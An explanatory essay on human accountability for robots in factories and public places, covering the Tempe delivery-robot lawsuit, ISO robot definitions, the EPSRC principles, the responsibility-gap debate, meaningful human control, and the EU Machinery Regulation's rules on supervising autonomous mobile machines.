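# Human accountability for robots in factories and in public places

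## What does it mean to hold a person accountable for a robot?

Human accountability for robots is the principle that an identifiable human or company must answer for what a robot does, and that somebody must be able to notice when the robot goes wrong and step in. It applies both to a welding arm behind a fence in a car plant and to a delivery robot on a pavement. The general principle is hard to object to, but people disagree about what it requires in practice, particularly when one human looks after many machines or when the people nearby had no say in whether the machine should be there.

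On 22 September 2023, a six-wheeled food delivery robot crossed in front of Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at a garage on Arizona State University's Tempe campus. The robot belonged to Starship Technologies, which makes and operates such robots. Perez waited for it to pass and walked behind it. Her lawyers allege that it then reversed without warning, hit her lower leg and knocked her down, as FOX 10 Phoenix reported in *Robot delivery gone wrong*. The robot struck her several times, according to the police report, which the radio station KJZZ described in *Lawsuit claims ASU employee was struck, injured by a food delivery robot* (2026). Starship disputes liability. Its lawyers argue that Perez contributed to her injuries and that some of her health problems predated the accident, according to the Serbian newspaper Kurir, in *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*. The first hearing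 is due in February 2027, so no court has yet tested either account.

Arizona gives delivery robots the same rights and duties as pedestrians, KJZZ noted, but nobody can question a robot or make it pay damages, so people have to answer for Perez's fall. Starship's engineers built the robot and the software that steers it, and its managers put it on the campus. The lawsuit claims that an employee was also watching remotely. Arizona requires a company that runs these robots to have an agent who actively monitors them and can take physical control. Perez's lawyers have sued both the company and the employee, whose name they don't know. They allege that the employee either failed to step in as Perez walked past or steered the robot backwards into her, FOX 10 Phoenix reported.

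### The robots and the people around them

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. Autonomy here means the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and its sensors, without human intervention. A mechanical arm that a human steers from a distance at every moment is therefore only a "robotic device". Holding a person accountable for a robot is difficult because, by this definition, nobody is guiding it for at least some of the time.

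ISO defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator (roughly, an arm of jointed or sliding segments) that moves in three or more axes under automatic control and does automation work in an industrial environment. It can be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform. ISO defines a service robot as one that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment, in personal or professional use, such as carrying items, cleaning, inspection and giving people directions. It puts medical robots in a separate class.

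Before 2021, ISO's definition of a service robot excluded industrial automation. The International Federation of Robotics points out in *World Robotics* that the current edition has dropped this exclusion, so a wheeled robot that carries parts around a factory now counts as a service robot. If it has an arm, the federation's statisticians count the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot. That may suit a sales survey, but the older division is more useful for accountability because it roughly follows who controls the place. Under that division, industrial robots do industrial automation, usually on a site that the employer controls, while service robots deliver, clean, guide or perform outside it. ISO may move back towards classifying robots by purpose. A note in the draft of the next edition, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), sorts robots into industrial, service and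 medical by intended use. ISO closed voting on the draft on 1 May 2026, and the 2021 text remains the published standard.

The federation also divides transport robots by whether they work in places with public traffic. In places without it, such as a warehouse, only people trained in how to behave around the robot may cross its path. In places with public traffic, the robot has to cope with untrained visitors who may act unsafely.

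Several parties are involved with any robot. The manufacturer designs and builds it. ISO's definition of an industrial robot excludes the gripper or welding gun at the end of the arm, so a factory robot usually also needs an integrator, the firm that combines the robot with tools, guards and controls into a working installation. The deployer is the organisation that puts the robot to use, whether it owns the machine or rents it. An operator runs a robot directly, on site or remotely. A supervisor watches over one or more robots that work by themselves, and can stop them. A bystander is someone near the robot who neither works with it nor agreed to be near it.

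One company can fill several of these roles, and at Tempe Starship was both manufacturer and deployer. Perez was at work when the robot hit her, but the robot was no part of her job, so she was a bystander. The employee connected to the robot remotely is harder to classify. ISO defines an operator as the "person designated to start, monitor and stop the intended operation", which covers both driving and watching, and the draft edition adds changing settings and programs. Perez's lawyers have in effect pleaded that the employee was either an operator who steered the robot into her or, if the robot was moving by itself, a supervisor who failed to act. A failure to act is usually harder to prove.

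### Accountability, responsibility and liability

These three words mean different things in the Tempe case, though people use them almost interchangeably. Accountability means having to explain an outcome and answer for it. Perez could reasonably want to know why the robot reversed, and whether software or a human sent it back. Starship designed the robot and, according to the lawsuit, employed the person watching it, so it is best placed to tell her.

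Responsibility is the duty to look after something, and it exists before anything goes wrong. If the lawsuit's account of the remote employee is accurate, he or she was responsible for that robot during the shift. Starship had the wider responsibility of giving the employee a workable way to do the job.

Liability means owing compensation or facing a penalty under the law. Perez's lawyers rely on two legal grounds, negligence and strict product liability. For negligence, they must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. For strict product liability, they must show that the robot was defective and unreasonably dangerous, so Starship could owe her money even if every employee had been careful. Somebody can also be liable without explaining what happened. A Starship employee told the police that he wanted Perez's details so that he could offer her insurance information and "promo codes",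 according to the police report that 404 Media obtained for *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. The insurance information could help Perez seek compensation, but it would not tell her why the robot reversed.

### Three conditions

The principle requires that someone be identified in advance as accountable for the robot, and that this person be able to detect faults and intervene.

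The words "in advance" matter because after an accident everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else. At Tempe the company's identity was never in doubt, but the employee is still unnamed in the lawsuit. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the accountable person is meant to be the company or the employee. A company can be identified, explain itself and pay, but it cannot look at a screen or press a stop button. It meets the second and third conditions only through the humans it employs and the equipment it gives them. So when the accountable person is a company, one has to ask whether it put a human in a position to notice and act.

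Detection depends on what that human can perceive. Even an attentive supervisor could not have seen Perez step behind the robot without a view of that area. Intervention depends largely on time. When a robot backs into someone standing close behind it, a distant human has almost no chance to prevent the first blow. If the robot did go on hitting Perez after she fell, a supervisor who was watching had longer to stop it, so the allegation of a failure to intervene is stronger for the later blows.

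Each condition can hold without the others. A supervisor may be able to see and stop everything the robot does, while a person it has hurt doesn't know whom to contact. It is worse when a company names someone to take the blame who can neither see the fault nor stop the machine.

The principle does not require one human per robot. One person may answer for several, and robots often save little labor if each needs someone to watch it all day. But the three conditions are not equally easy to meet as the number of robots grows. A register can list one person as responsible for a thousand robots, but a supervisor who looks at ten robots in turn, for six seconds each, leaves each one unwatched for 54 seconds of every minute. Robots that work as a group may also exchange information to coordinate their motions, which ISO calls "robot cooperation". A fault in that exchange may not be visible in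 any single robot, which is a reason for someone to answer for the group as a whole.

### From Asimov's laws to the British principles

The best-known rules for robots apply to the robots themselves. In the science fiction stories collected as *I, Robot* in 1950, Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two. Asimov needed the laws for his plots, many of which depend on the laws going wrong, but they later shaped what the public expected of real machines.

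In 2009 Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods of Ohio State University, who studied how people work with automated systems, argued that their colleagues should stop thinking in terms of Asimov's laws. Robots of the time could not reliably recognise a human, let alone judge what might harm one. They thought the larger problem was that the first law makes the robot responsible for safety, when legally a robot is a product and its owner or manufacturer is liable. After an accident, people look for whoever set the machine up wrongly, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods also noted that manufacturers and other organisations commonly blame human error for an accident even when the system was running by itself.

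They proposed three laws of their own:

- A human may not deploy a robot unless the humans and robots, as a working system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
- A robot must respond to humans as fits their roles. It might ignore a hacker completely, and it might ask someone who exceeds his authority to have a superior confirm the order.
- A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, so long as this allows a smooth transfer of control to others and is consistent with the first two laws.

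Two of Murphy and Woods's three laws still have a robot as their grammatical subject, but the work they call for falls to designers and deployers. Under the first law, Murphy and Woods wanted formal safety plans, emergency checklists, and a recorder on every robot so that investigators could reconstruct what it had been doing. They complained that designers did not yet make it standard for robots to stop or return home when they lost their signal.

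Their third law also limits the idea that a human should always be able to intervene. Remote operators see the scene through an interface, with a delay, and may be tired or overloaded. Murphy and Woods thought it absurd for a robot to wait for such a person's permission before a simple reflex, and they accepted that a human might not be allowed to override the robot at all where reactions have to be very fast. The first law places a heavy duty on whoever deploys a robot, but none of the laws gives an injured bystander a way to find out who that is.

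In September 2010, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds research in the United Kingdom, and its counterpart for the arts and humanities held a retreat for people from technology, industry, law, the social sciences and the arts. The participants drafted five rules for robotics, which the EPSRC put online in 2011. The rules later appeared in a journal, with the original commentary, as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped draft the rules, writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that officials feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food.

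Under Rule 2, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", and robots should comply with existing law, including privacy law, as far as is practicable. The drafters meant responsibility to extend beyond the designer. Users can make a robot do things its designers did not foresee, and the owner sometimes has to supervise the user, as when a parent buys a robot for a child. But Boden and colleagues insist that if a robot's actions break the law, legal and moral responsibility always lies with one or more human beings.

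Rule 5 reads, "The person with legal responsibility for a robot should be attributed." In the version for general readers, it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. In Britain, the state keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, but nobody has to register as the owner of a dog or cat. The drafters preferred the car model because people will want to stop a robot that is doing harm and may also want compensation. They suggested a licence and a register, either for all robots or only for those whose ownership is not obvious, such as a robot that roams outside a house or works in a school or hospital. Alternatively, each robot could come with a searchable online licence that records its maker and the human who acquired it. Neither scheme would settle who pays, since a designer and a user might share the fault, but the register would give the injured party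 a place to start.

Bryson explains the rule in much the same way. If a car smashes into your house, you can trace the owner from the number plate even if the car is empty, and the same should be true of a robot. The comparison helps with tracing the owner, but a car on the road normally has a driver as well as a registered keeper, and the driver watches and brakes. A number plate on a delivery robot would meet the first of the three conditions but not the other two. Starship would easily have complied with rule 5 at Tempe, but that would not have prevented Perez's fall.

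The philosopher Vincent Müller (2017) objected to the rules on different grounds. In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, he agreed with their general direction but argued that they confuse what the law already requires with what the drafters think is ethically right. What is legal is not always ethical, and vice versa. Readers who mistake a legal obligation for an ethical suggestion may think compliance is optional, and a document that mostly repeats the law leaves out the ethical demands that go beyond it. His clearest example is the phrase "as far as is practicable" in rule 2, since nobody is allowed to obey the law only as far as is practicable.

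Müller thought that Rule 5 simply restates existing law. He argued that "person" should read "legal person", which covers companies and states as well as human beings. He also doubted that each robot has only one such person, because the user, the seller and the manufacturer all have responsibilities at the same time. He thought that existing liability law might well be adequate, since there were already other products for which it is difficult to identify a particular human who is liable.

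Bryson in effect defends the rules as policy in a paper she gave at a 2016 workshop, where Müller also developed his criticism. She argues that policy need not be law and that much of it is never written down. The drafters wanted to tell the public and the industry that robots are ordinary manufactured goods, so existing law should be adequate for them. They worried that people beguiled by robots might blame the machine for damage that a bad manufacturer or user had caused, and that companies would take advantage of this. To convey that message, the rules should repeat the law. Bryson concedes that not every conceivable robot is an ordinary product.

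Müller is right that "legal person" would have been the better term. His complaint about shared responsibility applies to the wording of rule 5 but not to the commentary, which explicitly allows for it. He is least convincing when he treats the rule as a mere repetition of the law. General liability law makes somebody liable for a robot, but it doesn't ensure that a woman on the ground in a parking garage can find out who. That requires a number plate, a register or something similar, which is why the drafters spent most of their commentary on identifying who is liable.

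Bryson's confidence in existing law is also open to question. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, argues that when a robot takes over what a human used to do, the change may itself affect how people attribute responsibility, and that existing systems of law and ethics may need to develop in response. Some philosophers go further and hold that a machine can cause harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible, a "responsibility gap". If they are right, people could not always comply with rule 2.

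## Why must the accountable party be human?

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Andreas Matthias. When a machine does harm, people usually blame the operator if the machine was working as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer if it wasn't. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that blaming either one becomes unfair once a machine can learn. He thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

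### Matthias's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
- The manufacturer of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do once it has learned from its surroundings.
- The operator cannot do so either.
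- Therefore, when such a machine does harm, it may be unfair to blame anybody.

Matthias takes the premise about control from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. Most people accept it in ordinary cases. If a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician. Society bears the loss, for instance through taxes or insurance.

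Operators can normally control a machine because its manual lists what it will do in normal use. Responsibility passes from the manufacturer to the operator along with that control. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If you burn your house down with one, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that changes its own behaviour soon stops matching its manual.

Manufacturers gradually lose control as machines do more of their own learning. A programmer who writes every line of code can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, so its makers have to test it to infer what it has learned. A machine that uses reinforcement learning improves by trial and error and may keep experimenting after delivery, which makes mistakes part of how it works. Matthias imagines a successor to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, that discovers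 galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

He did not think a human supervisor could solve the problem. One of his examples was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He said that if a human expert were available to check every such machine, nobody would need the machines.

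### A hospital robot after an update

Suppose a hospital rents a wheeled robot to carry meals through its corridors. For a year the robot stops and waits whenever someone comes within two metres. Then one night the manufacturer installs new software that it trained on recordings from all its robots, and the robot starts to squeeze past people instead. The next afternoon it catches a visitor's walking frame, and she falls and breaks her wrist.

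Nobody in the corridor could have stopped the robot in time, but the premise about control does not specify when a person needs to have it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, uses the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She cannot control the car during the seizure, but it is fair to blame her because she knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. On this view, blame requires a causal link to the harm, a deliberate decision and the relevant knowledge, but not control over everything that follows. In the hospital case, somebody decided to release the update, and somebody else may have decided to accept updates automatically.

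Although the manufacturer could not have foreseen this visitor and this walking frame, it could have foreseen that a robot which drives closer to people will sometimes hit one, and it could have compared the old and new software in a mock corridor. Matthias's machines could not be tested this way before use, because he expected useful ones to learn in operation, with no clear line between training and use. An update restores that line, because the manufacturer decides when to release it. Even if the robot did learn on the job, the manufacturer could set limits that learning cannot alter, such as the distance at which the robot stops. The manufacturer's foresight is only statistical, but so is that of the driver with epilepsy, and it is enough to make driving wrong. Matthias dismisses such foresight because knowing that 97% of lifts perform well does not guarantee that any one of them will.

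Matthias has a better case about the hospital. If the manufacturer did not announce the update, the staff were relying on a manual that no longer described the robot. But the manufacturer had then taken back the control that the manual gave the hospital, and by Matthias's own reasoning it should have taken back the responsibility too. If the manufacturer did announce the change and the hospital ignored the notice, they share the fault. The handbook chapter is stricter and treats the user as the most obvious culprit, since users have a duty to find out what their machines might do. That seems harsh on a hospital that cannot inspect the software.

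This leaves only harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen even after careful testing, and the chapter concedes that a gap may exist there. Such a case resembles the vehicle on Mars, except that a visitor has broken her wrist. Even if nobody deserves blame, she needs somebody to explain what happened and correct the robot.

### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers accept that a gap can open and ask how to prevent it. Campaigners and diplomats worried about autonomous weapons had already demanded "meaningful human control", meaning that humans rather than computers should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The phrase was popular, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary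 conditions, called tracking and tracing, and suggested that these could also apply to cars and service robots. They argued that human presence is not enough. For example, someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on has neither the information nor the options that control requires.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, across a range of situations that includes ones that have not yet come up. The two philosophers describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without error, by looking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The hospital robot could fail in the same way. If it gave frail patients plenty of room only because it had learned to react to pale hospital gowns, it would not do the same for a frail visitor in a dark coat.

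A robot can also do exactly what its immediate user wants and still fail the condition. The kitchen wants hot meals delivered quickly, while the hospital wants nobody knocked over. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes proximal tracking (here, of the kitchen's wishes) from distal tracking (here, of the hospital's), and points out that a system can do the first perfectly and still fail at the second. The updated robot may well do this, since squeezing past people gets the food there sooner. One remedy is to change the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for autonomous cars that cannot cope with cyclists, and a hospital could likewise send its robot through service corridors that visitors don't use.

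Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold its behaviour against them. A robot can easily be deployed without anyone meeting both conditions. An engineer at the robot's manufacturer knows that the update lets it pass closer to people, but assumes that the hospital will decide whether that is acceptable. The hospital's facilities manager knows that complaints will come to her, but believes that the robot still stops at two metres. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern between programmers and military commanders, and accept that it produces a responsibility gap.

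Before anyone gets hurt, the manufacturer would have to tell the hospital manager what had changed in the new software, and she would need enough training to understand it. Van den Hoven had earlier argued that a pilot must check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and that a pilot who fails to check may be responsible for being helpless later. Designers have to make such checks possible. The hospital manager would probably need to try the new software in an empty corridor and have the right to refuse it.

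Both conditions are hard to turn into specifications. People can agree that a robot should track the relevant reasons and still disagree about which reasons those are. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which tries to make the theory usable for engineers, observed that nobody had yet described general system properties that would put the two conditions into practice in different settings. Still, tracing lets a deployer ask of any robot which person at the site both understands the machine and knows that they will have to answer for it.

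### Is anything missing?

Daniel Tigard, a philosopher at the Technical University of Munich, denies that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can include new technologies. John Danaher presents Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If we can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and we can't blame a machine either, then nobody ought to be blamed, so it is a mistake to demand a culprit and again there is no gap.

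The second half of the dilemma is too quick. The injured visitor can reasonably want an explanation and some assurance that the robot won't do it again, even if it is a mistake for her to look for a culprit. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, partly meets this need. He wants designers to build certain devices, such as robotic assistants, to recognise when a human demands an answer and respond. A robot that could report why it drove so close would help, but it could not owe her the answer, and she would still depend on someone to make the report truthful and act on what it revealed.

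Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, also dispute the premise about control. Research in cognitive science suggests that people often have limited insight into and control over their own behaviour, yet we still hold each other responsible. If so, Matthias's conditions cannot explain what is special about machines. Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but welcomes some of them, because a machine can spare people a choice in which every option is seriously wrong. That argument has little force in a hospital corridor, where the robot could have avoided such a choice by waiting.

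### Sharing the responsibility

Another answer to Matthias is that too many people are responsible, rather than none. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had left out warning lights. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that although each person's share of the blame was hard to work out, this did not mean that nobody was to blame. Ordinary people seem to think about machines in a similar way, as *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites empirical work by Noh in which laypeople spread responsibility across a network of humans and AI.

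This description probably fits most robot accidents best, but it is little help to the victim. The visitor would have to find the manager who wanted faster deliveries, the engineer who trained the software, the tester who approved it and whoever at the hospital left automatic updates switched on. Each of them can blame the others. It would be simpler to hold the organisation responsible. A 2022 paper, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, rejects group responsibility for AI because the people involved have no moral connection, only a shared involvement with a machine. That objection works against a loose chain of suppliers but is weaker against a company, whose staff work under common rules and managers, and which the law already treats as a single person.

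Organisations can also take decisions that most of their members oppose. Suppose three managers at the manufacturer vote separately on whether an update is safe in crowds and whether it is reliable on ramps, and the company will release it only if it passes both votes. Anna thinks it meets both tests. Ben thinks it is safe in crowds but unreliable on ramps, and Carla thinks the reverse. The update passes each vote by two to one, so the company releases it, although two of the three managers, Ben and Carla, can truthfully say they thought it was not ready.

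*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Braham and van Hees about certain procedures for making group decisions. If such a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and does not divide responsibility for different parts of the outcome among different people, then a single person must determine the decision. The result covers only a particular type of group choice, so it does not show that every company must let one person decide. But it gives a manufacturer a reason to have one named person hear everyone else and then decide whether to release an update.

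### Could the robot answer for itself?

In February 2017 the European Parliament, in its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. A more radical, long-term option was to give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", who would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

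More than 150 experts in fields including robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They thought it overestimated even the most advanced robots. They argued that a robot could not have the legal status of a human being, because it would then hold human rights such as the right to dignity. In their view it could not have the status of a company either, because a company has humans who represent and direct it.

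The Commission never proposed the new status. In 2019 an expert group it had set up concluded that robots did not need legal personality, since existing persons or bodies could be held responsible for harm caused by robots. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act instead placed duties on those who supply and use the systems.

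The critics were right about robots like the one in the hospital. An electronic person could pay the visitor only with money that some human or company had given it, so insurance would be a simpler way to compensate the visitor. If that money ran short, the robot's legal status might shield the manufacturer from having to pay the rest. Blaming the robot would achieve even less. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that there is no point in holding something responsible if the moral reactions of others cannot affect it. The chapter leaves open whether machines might one day be affected in this way, but considers it absurd to blame present ones.

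*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) still recommends that the state and third parties find ways to hold a potentially harmful AI agent, or someone connected with it such as an owner, to account. It covers software agents that may have no operator or identifiable manufacturer. A robot is usually easier to trace to a person, because someone had to buy or rent it and someone charges its battery.

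### Blame and duty

Matthias and most of his critics argue about blame for something that has already happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account afterwards when something goes wrong, and that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems grow more complex. But somebody can also take on a duty in advance, such as testing every update before the robot goes back among visitors. Matthias hardly discusses this. In a footnote he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings about its dangers, but he sets this aside as "a different point".

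It is the main point for the principle of human accountability. The facilities manager can commit to testing each new version without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with it, so Matthias's objection about foresight does not apply to her. Her test might also prevent the broken wrist, whereas blame comes afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* similarly replaces the responsibility gap with a "control gap", where the task is to build systems with a morally acceptable level of risk instead of finding someone to blame.

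Blame still matters, but it often depends on an earlier duty. If the manufacturer had promised to test its updates and didn't, the visitor can say exactly what it did wrong. If nobody had agreed to test anything, she faces the argument about foresight again. The handbook chapter maintains that a gap in blame need not be a disaster, because a programmer can correct the fault and prevent a repetition even if nobody deserves punishment. That is reasonable, provided somebody has a duty to correct the fault.

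The best reason for the accountable party to be human is that a robot cannot undertake to look after anyone, or care whether it has done so. This holds even though a robot programmed to run its own safety checks may do so more reliably than a tired employee would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want individual humans in the chain who are both able and motivated to prevent harm. Giving someone a duty on paper does not make them either. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where the designated person lacks the authority to intervene, and it would be unfair to blame a supervisor in that position.

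### A person or a company?

These arguments leave open whether the duty should belong to an individual or a company. The tracing condition requires at least one individual, because a company can understand a robot only through the people who work for it. Mark Coeckelbergh similarly writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that an organisation may have legal personhood but its responsibility remains traceable to human beings. Müller, however, wanted rule 5 to refer to a "legal person", which would let a company fill the role.

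Companies have practical advantages as the accountable party. The facilities manager may resign or go on holiday, while the hospital still has its robot and its duty to visitors. The hospital also decides how much time she gets for testing, and it can pay compensation that would ruin her. But only a human can watch the robot in the corridor and decide that it isn't fit to be there. The obvious arrangement is for the hospital to hold the duty and appoint her to carry it out, which works well unless they disagree. If she refuses the update and her director overrules her, the hospital is still accountable as an organisation, but the theories differ on whether the director is also personally accountable.

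## What must the responsible person be able to notice and do?

Whether the hospital or its facilities manager answers for the meal robot, somebody has to watch over it while it works. European law describes that job fairly precisely. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for the design of machines that companies sell or put into service in the EU. It replaces a 2006 directive based on the assumption that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. That assumption does not fit a robot that drives itself.

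The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. An EU amendment in July 2026 changed how the regulation deals with AI, but not its starting date or its rules on supervision. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French occupational risk body, still gave the January date in August.

### The supervisory function

Annex III of the regulation has special rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. This definition includes the meal robot but not a stationary welding arm. The regulation as a whole excludes machines specially designed for the police or the military.

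A supervisor is "a person responsible for the supervision of autonomous mobile machinery". Someone who guides a machine by remote control is a driver. The remote employee at Tempe could have been either, depending on whether he or she was steering.

The supervisory function is the device that connects the supervisor to the machine. The regulation describes it as "remote non permanent surveillance", in which the supervisor receives information or alerts and can give limited orders. The supervisor may therefore look away, and the alerts are supposed to bring him or her back. Where such a function is relevant, section 3.2.4 sets these requirements:

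- The information must give the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of how the machine is operating, moving and positioning itself safely in its area.
- It must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
- The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- The device must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.
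- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

Nobody can fully meet the requirement for alerts if it is taken literally, because a manufacturer cannot program a robot to recognise a situation that nobody foresaw. But the robot can report cruder signs of trouble, such as an unexplained stop, too much current in a wheel motor or contact with something. The supervisor then has to work out what happened.

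The list of permitted orders is short because a supervisor with a partial view could do harm by telling the robot to hurry up or to ignore an obstacle. The device must not offer those options.

Read literally, the rule about seeing the machine means that if the camera fails and the supervisor can no longer see the corridor, the device must reject even an order to stop. The drafters were probably thinking of orders to start or move, since nobody should restart a robot without being able to see it. A sensible manufacturer would treat the supervisory function as inactive when there is no picture, in which case the robot has to stop by itself.

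The "active" requirement can also be met with nobody watching. If the hospital left the supervisor's tablet switched on in an empty office, the robot would keep delivering lunch. The regulation covers how manufacturers design machines, so it requires only a device through which somebody could supervise. The hospital still has to put a trained person in front of it, and Section 3.2.4 does not limit how many robots that person may supervise.

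### What only the robot can do

Under section 3.3, the control system of an autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives it an order. If the supervisor sends the meal robot into an alcove where a patient is standing, the robot must still stop. Each remote control must also clearly identify the machine it controls and affect only that machine, which matters when several identical robots work on one floor.

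Some arithmetic shows why the robot has to do this itself. Suppose it moves at 1.5 metres per second, roughly a brisk walk, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Somebody steps out of a doorway. The video takes 0.25 seconds to reach a supervisor in another building. She needs 1.5 seconds to see the problem and press stop, and her order takes another 0.25 seconds to get back. The robot's stopping distance is what it covers before the brakes act, plus what it covers while braking:

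distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The delay is 2 seconds, so the robot travels 3 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.56 metres before it stops, about 3.6 metres in all. If an onboard sensor triggers the brakes after 0.1 seconds, the robot stops in about 0.7 metres.

A better network would not help much. Even with no transmission delay, the robot would still need 2.8 metres to stop, because most of the delay is the supervisor's reaction. Slowing the robot down helps more, but for her to stop it within the sensor's 0.7 metres, it would have to travel at about 0.34 metres per second, and the soup would be cold by the time it arrived. The 1.5 seconds is also optimistic, since it assumes that she is already looking at the right screen.

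Before its update, the hospital's robot stopped when anyone came within two metres. A sensor can stop the robot in that distance with more than a metre to spare, but this supervisor cannot. The machine therefore has to handle anything that happens within a second or two, such as a child running across the corridor or a walking frame catching on a wheel.

The supervisor can catch faults that last longer or recur. She can see that the robot has parked across a fire exit, keeps driving at a locked door, or is still pushing against someone it has knocked over. Over a week she may notice that it passes people more closely than it used to, though no single pass would trigger an alert.

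The responsible person can also help when a sensor fails. A robot that cannot detect a glass door will not send an alert about it, but she may recognise the door on the video if she is watching and the camera is independent of the failed sensor. Otherwise, only testing beforehand could prevent the collision.

### Emergency stops and robots that fall over

A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button when something has gone wrong. A protective stop is usually automatic. A safety device, such as a light curtain (a row of beams across an opening), stops the machine when it detects that somebody has come too close. Safety engineers rely mainly on protective stops and treat the emergency stop as a supplement, which makes sense given how long people take to react.

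Machines can stop in several ways. The electrical safety standard for machinery distinguishes three categories:

- In category 0, the machine loses power immediately.
- In category 1, it keeps power until it has come to a controlled stop, and then loses it.
- In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

Cutting the power is the safest option for most industrial machines, because they soon stop. A two-legged humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so it falls when it loses power. Some humanoids now weigh close to 200 pounds (90 kg). Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that one "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers told the newspaper that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid.

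Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, looked at how much of an ordinary factory safety system would still work with a humanoid robot. The researchers, who work for Siemens, had a small humanoid pick up and put down a one-inch cube in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If anyone broke the curtain's beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stand still and keep its balance. The robot was also supposed to stand still if it lost the connection, and it could not move again until a person reset the system.

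The equipment that handles a stop command until it leaves the controller is conventional, and engineers know how to calculate its reliability. In a Siemens reference system for ordinary machines, the part that detects the press of the button should fail dangerously about once in a billion hours, and the part that decides to stop the machine about once in 200 million hours. But the reference system ends with two switches that cut the power, which a walking humanoid cannot have. The humanoid depends instead on its own balancing software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating, and Ding and colleagues could give no comparable failure rate for that part. Siemens sells safety controllers, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but here its researchers identified a problem that those controllers do not solve.

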